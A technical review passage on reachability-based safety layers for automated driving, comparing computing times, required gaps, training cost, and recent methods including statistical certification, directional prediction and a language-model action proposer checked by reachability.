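The layer had found no lateral plan at the start of about 32 of the retained scenes, so some training drives may have begun without a verified plan. The layer's output also depends on its stored plan and on which drivers have already broken a rule. Engineers could count this information as part of the state, but the policy does not observe it, so two situations may look identical to the agent when the layer treats them differently.

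The layer fails the second condition for a perfect filter, because it alters safe proposals that end with the steering slightly turned and rejects other safe proposals because of its simplifications. How far it falls short also depends on what other drivers might do. If they might do anything lawful, many of the layer's restrictions are necessary. In training, however, they only repeat recorded movements, so many of the actions it forbids would have been harmless.

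A weaker result follows from the same reasoning. If the layer would leave its own corrected trajectories unchanged when the policy proposed them, the best policy behind the layer is as good as the best policy that uses only trajectories the layer accepts. Projection onto a single convex region has this property, though the layer's ranking of corridors could occasionally break it. In the long run, training behind the layer would then reduce performance no more than using the layer on the road does anyway. This fits the 2020 result, in which the better protected agent and the agents protected only after training reached the goal equally often.

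Neither result shows how long learning takes, and PPO with a neural network has no general guarantee of finding the best policy. Oh and colleagues recommend training and driving with the most permissive filter available. For Wang and Althoff's layer, that would mean restoring some of the options, such as swerving, that they left out to save computing time.

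## Is the layer fast enough, and does it leave room to drive?

The layer has no spare computing time to restore options such as swerving. Wang and Althoff measured an average of 473.25 milliseconds per run on a server processor, but their planner needs a new trajectory every 400 milliseconds. The delay does no harm in simulation, where traffic pauses during the computation, but a real car travelling at 20 m/s covers about 9.5 metres during an average run.

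### Where the time goes

| Step | Average time | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting other road users | 184.77 ms | 39% |
| Longitudinal driving corridors | 107.37 ms | 23% |
| Lateral optimisation | 67.67 ms | 14% |
| Longitudinal optimisation | 43.95 ms | 9% |
| Invariably safe set | 42.53 ms | 9% |
| Lateral driving corridors | 4.10 ms | 1% |
| Not itemised | 22.86 ms | 5% |

The two optimisations together take 111.62 milliseconds, less than a quarter of the total. The layer spends most of its time working out which parts of the road are free.

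Wang and Althoff reply that they built the software from separate modules for quick prototyping, and that it would run faster with only the core C++ code and no Python interfaces. The best support for this is the prediction software that Koschi and Althoff ran in a BMW in 2019. It was written entirely in C++ and took 9.86 milliseconds on average for a two-second horizon, on a processor slowed to 1.2 GHz to save energy and limit heat.

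That is about 19 times faster than Wang and Althoff's prediction, but the BMW's software also computed fewer time steps. It used eight steps of 0.25 seconds for a two-second prediction, while Wang and Althoff use 50 steps of 0.04 seconds. Computing time grows in proportion to the number of steps, so 50 steps would have taken the BMW about 62 milliseconds. If Wang and Althoff's prediction took 62 milliseconds, their average would fall to about 350 milliseconds. The comparison is rough because the scenes and processors differed, but it makes Wang and Althoff's reply plausible.

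### An average does not meet a deadline

A layer that averages 350 milliseconds could still miss a 400-millisecond deadline many times an hour. Wang and Althoff do not report the longest time or the spread. Difficult scenes probably take longest, because prediction time grows with the number of road users and the layer may have to try several corridors.

An average computation time can hide slow cycles, as it did on the BMW. Koschi and Althoff describe their prediction as fast enough for 50 updates a second, which allows 20 milliseconds each, but some cycles must have taken longer. The standard deviation was 12.02 milliseconds, and it could not have exceeded 10 if every cycle had taken between 0 and 20 milliseconds. Koschi and Althoff attribute most of the outliers to other software running on the same computer, so a safety layer may need its own processor.

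If a result is late, the vehicle can safely continue on its last verified plan. At 473 milliseconds per attempt, the layer could finish four attempts before a two-second plan ran out. But if dense traffic causes the delay, all four attempts may be slow, and the emergency planner would then have to take over.

Engineers can also limit the computation in each cycle. Yang and colleagues stop their optimiser after 200 iterations. It averaged 155 iterations and 34 milliseconds in their simulations. If it doesn't converge within the limit, the vehicle uses a feasible but imperfect solution or the rest of its previous trajectory, with an emergency stop as the last resort.

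Computing time also increases the gap the vehicle must keep. In the highway scene, the ego vehicle needs a gap of 46 metres to hold 20 m/s behind a car travelling at the same speed. If the computation takes another 0.47 seconds, the car ahead may have been braking for that long before the new plan begins. The required gap then grows to about 55 metres, and each tenth of a second saved in computing would shorten it by two metres.

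### The cost of training

The layer also has to run millions of times if developers use it during training. In the 2020 lane-changing study, Krasowski and colleagues write that training with their layer took 16 times as much computing time as training without it, but the average times they give per step, 5.46 seconds with the layer and 0.112 seconds without, differ by a factor of about 49.

The two figures agree if the factor of 16 refers to a whole training run. The protected agents needed one million steps, or about 63 days of computing, and the unprotected agents needed three million, or about 3.9 days. The protected agents therefore learned in fewer steps but took about 16 times as long. Parallel processors can shorten both runs.

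Most of the extra time went into generating every candidate trajectory for every manoeuvre and comparing each with the predicted traffic. An unprotected agent needs only one trajectory, for the manoeuvre it has chosen. This version took more than five seconds per decision, while its planned manoeuvres lasted at most 2.7 seconds, so it could not have controlled a car. Krasowski and colleagues acknowledge that the software would need optimising before use in real vehicles.

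Wang and Althoff's layer is much faster, although the two studies may have used different hardware. A million runs at 473 milliseconds would take about five and a half days on one processor.

### How predicted traffic fills the road

Predicted areas grow roughly with the square of time. For the car in the highway scene, which starts at 20 m/s, Koschi and Althoff's default limits leave its position uncertain by 5 metres after one second, 21 after two, 46 after three and 74 after four. The growth slows towards the end because the car cannot brake below a standstill and its engine power is limited.

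This uncertainty matters most when the ego vehicle wants to change lanes. Suppose it drives at 20 m/s and wants to pull in between two cars that are also driving at 20 m/s. The car in front might brake fully, and the car behind might accelerate as hard as its engine allows. With braking limits of 8 m/s² and reaction times of 0.3 seconds, a plan that ends between them at 20 m/s needs a gap made up as follows:

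| Part of the gap | Two-second plan | One-second plan |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty about the other cars' positions | 21.2 m | 5.3 m |
| Safe distance to the car in front | 30.0 m | 22.0 m |
| Safe distance to the car behind | 21.6 m | 13.8 m |
| Length of the ego vehicle | 4.5 m | 4.5 m |
| Total | 77.3 m | 45.6 m |

At this speed, 77 metres is almost four seconds of driving. In a column of cars two seconds apart, the gaps are 40 metres long, so the layer would reject both plans. Krasowski and colleagues report the same problem with their layer. In dense traffic, their agent drove more cautiously than normal drivers because the predicted areas left it little free space.

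Frequent replanning helps when the ego vehicle follows another car, because each new prediction starts from that car's latest position. It helps less with a lane change, because the first plan that ends in the new lane must already satisfy the full end condition.

Traffic rules also help more in some situations than in others. On the multi-lane roads of the 2019 drives, the safe-distance rule left the BMW enough space in its own lane, but it does not create a gap in the next lane. To predict such a gap, the layer would have to assume that the driver behind will make room. Many drivers do, but no rule in the prediction requires it.

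A shorter horizon reduces the required gap in both situations. With a one-second plan, the gap for following at 20 m/s falls from 46 to 26 metres. However, one second is too short for a normal lane change, so the vehicle would have to move close to the lane marking first. At the present computing time, the stored plan would also run out after only two attempts.

Assuming tighter limits on other drivers' acceleration would leave the planner more room to drive, but Krasowski and colleagues warn that if the limits are too small, the prediction will miss real behaviour. Several recent methods are designed to tighten the limits only where the evidence supports it.

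### Gaining room by learning about other drivers

In simulated highway cut-ins, Yang and colleagues' learned limits let the car come as close as 1.48 metres to another vehicle, compared with 6.53 metres under fixed limits. The safety guarantee holds only within the learned limits.

Planning two trajectories also gives the vehicle more room to drive, because only their first five steps, or 0.4 seconds, must match. The trajectory based on expected behaviour can therefore continue into space that another driver might take, as long as the vehicle still has time to switch to the other trajectory. When Yang and colleagues lengthened the shared part to 20 steps or more, the vehicle often slowed down early and waited until the other driver's intention was clear.

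Hu (2026), in *Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference*, instead starts with a wide range of possible behaviour and narrows it as evidence arrives. In the main example, a car meets someone who may be a pedestrian or a Segway rider. Along one axis, a pedestrian can move at −2 to 2 m/s and a Segway rider at −8 to 0 m/s. While both remain plausible, the filter must allow for −8 to 2 m/s, so the person's possible positions after two seconds span 20 metres. Once the estimated probability of a Segway falls below 0.2, the filter rules it out and the span shrinks to 8 metres.

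The filter can mistakenly rule out the true possibility, or take too long to rule out either one. Hu tested it against a simulated opponent that had learned to move ambiguously, which kept the car's estimate close to even between the two and made it hard to tell in time which was true.

Because such errors are possible, Hu certifies the filter statistically. The method simulates N encounters from random starting states and counts the failures. If there are none, the failure probability is at most ε with confidence 1 − β, provided that

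(1 − ε)ᴺ ≤ β.

To show with 95% confidence that at most one encounter in 1,000 fails, developers need 2,995 simulations without a failure. For one in a million, they need about three million. Hu limits both the test and the use of the filter to situations where the estimates should be reliable. In the simulated example, this approach certified a considerably less restrictive filter than a standard test that doesn't account for the estimates' reliability. The result holds for a limited time and for people who behave like the simulated ones.

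### Computing only the direction that matters

Das and Ornik (2026), in *Fast Direction-Conditioned Reachability for Motion Prediction Under Model Uncertainty*, save time by computing only how far another vehicle could move towards the ego vehicle. They assume that the other vehicle's motion model is uncertain, with some terms wrong by 10% to 18%. They pick one model under which the vehicle could travel nearly as far in that direction as under any other, and compute the reachable set for that model alone, whereas the usual calculation covers every possible model at once.

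This took 0.154 seconds per vehicle instead of 0.457. In the reported directions, the smaller set reached at most 4.8% less far than the full one. In the simulation, the ego vehicle replanned every 0.4 seconds and avoided two other vehicles. Two predictions run one after another take about 0.31 seconds, which fits within that interval, but three would take about 0.46.

Das and Ornik state that their set does not enclose all possible motions. It can be much too small to the sides, and the chosen direction points to where the ego vehicle is now, not to where it will be in two seconds. A car in the next lane could therefore enter the ego vehicle's future path through an area outside the predicted set.

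Wang and Althoff's layer would probably gain little from this method because its prediction already avoids the slow calculation by using very simple motion models. During the 2019 drives, the C++ version handled an average of about 13 detected and phantom road users per cycle in 9.86 milliseconds.

### Reachability behind a language model

*SanDRA* leaves the prediction as it is and gives the layer several proposals. It describes the traffic scene in words to a large language model, which returns a ranked list of actions, each combining a change of speed with a choice of lane. SanDRA translates each action into temporal logic, adds the relevant traffic rules and computes the ego vehicle's reachable set under these conditions. If the set becomes empty at any time step, no motion can carry out the action safely and lawfully, and SanDRA moves on to the next action.

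A vehicle with a ranked list of proposals is less likely to get stuck when its first choice is blocked than one with Wang and Althoff's single proposal.

*SanDRA* can prove that an action is impossible but not that a drivable trajectory exists, because it over-approximates the ego vehicle's reachable set. An empty set rules the action out. If the set is not empty, a motion planner still has to find a trajectory inside it, as Wang and Althoff's optimiser does.

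The language model adds another timing problem, because it may run on a remote server and respond late or not at all. In that case, *SanDRA* switches to a fail-safe trajectory, as it does when no action on the list passes. Its guarantee also depends on how accurately it predicts the motion of other road users.

### Tests on real and small-scale vehicles

Wang and Althoff have tested their layer only in simulation, but several experiments have tried parts of the approach on vehicles.

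| Test | Vehicle | Planner | Other road users | Did the layer control the vehicle? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koschi and Althoff, 2018 | BMW 5 series in a car park | Fixed path at constant speed | A pedestrian | Yes |
| Koschi and Althoff, 2019 | BMW 7 series on public roads | Optimiser, run after the drives | Real traffic | No |
| Pek and Althoff | BMW 7 series | Not learned | Simulated vehicles and dummies | Yes |
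| Kochdumper and colleagues | F1tenth model car | Reinforcement learning | None moving | Yes |
| Yang and colleagues | 1:10-scale model car | Optimiser | A second model car | Yes |

The car-park test allowed for computing delays by starting each new trajectory a fixed time after the measurement. This is easy at 2 m/s, because the BMW travels only one metre during a half-second delay.

Yang and colleagues had one model car overtake another at a target speed of 3 m/s. They had modified the second car's hardware to make it swerve unpredictably, and in one run it cut abruptly into the first car's path. The planner widened its limits for the second car and kept a larger distance, and the first car overtook safely. When the second car moved more steadily, the limits stayed narrower and the first car passed closer to it. A laptop did the planning and a motion-capture system supplied both cars' positions,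 so the experiment did not test on-board sensors or computers.

The F1tenth test comes closest to Wang and Althoff's design because it combined a learned planner with a reachability layer, but it did not involve predicting traffic.

None of these experiments combines a learned planner, moving traffic and a full-size car under the layer's control, and none is a commercial deployment. As an intermediate step, developers could run the complete layer in a car with a human driver, as Koschi and Althoff did with the prediction alone. The layer would not steer, but developers could log every cycle to measure how long the slowest ones take and how often the layer finds no plan in real traffic.
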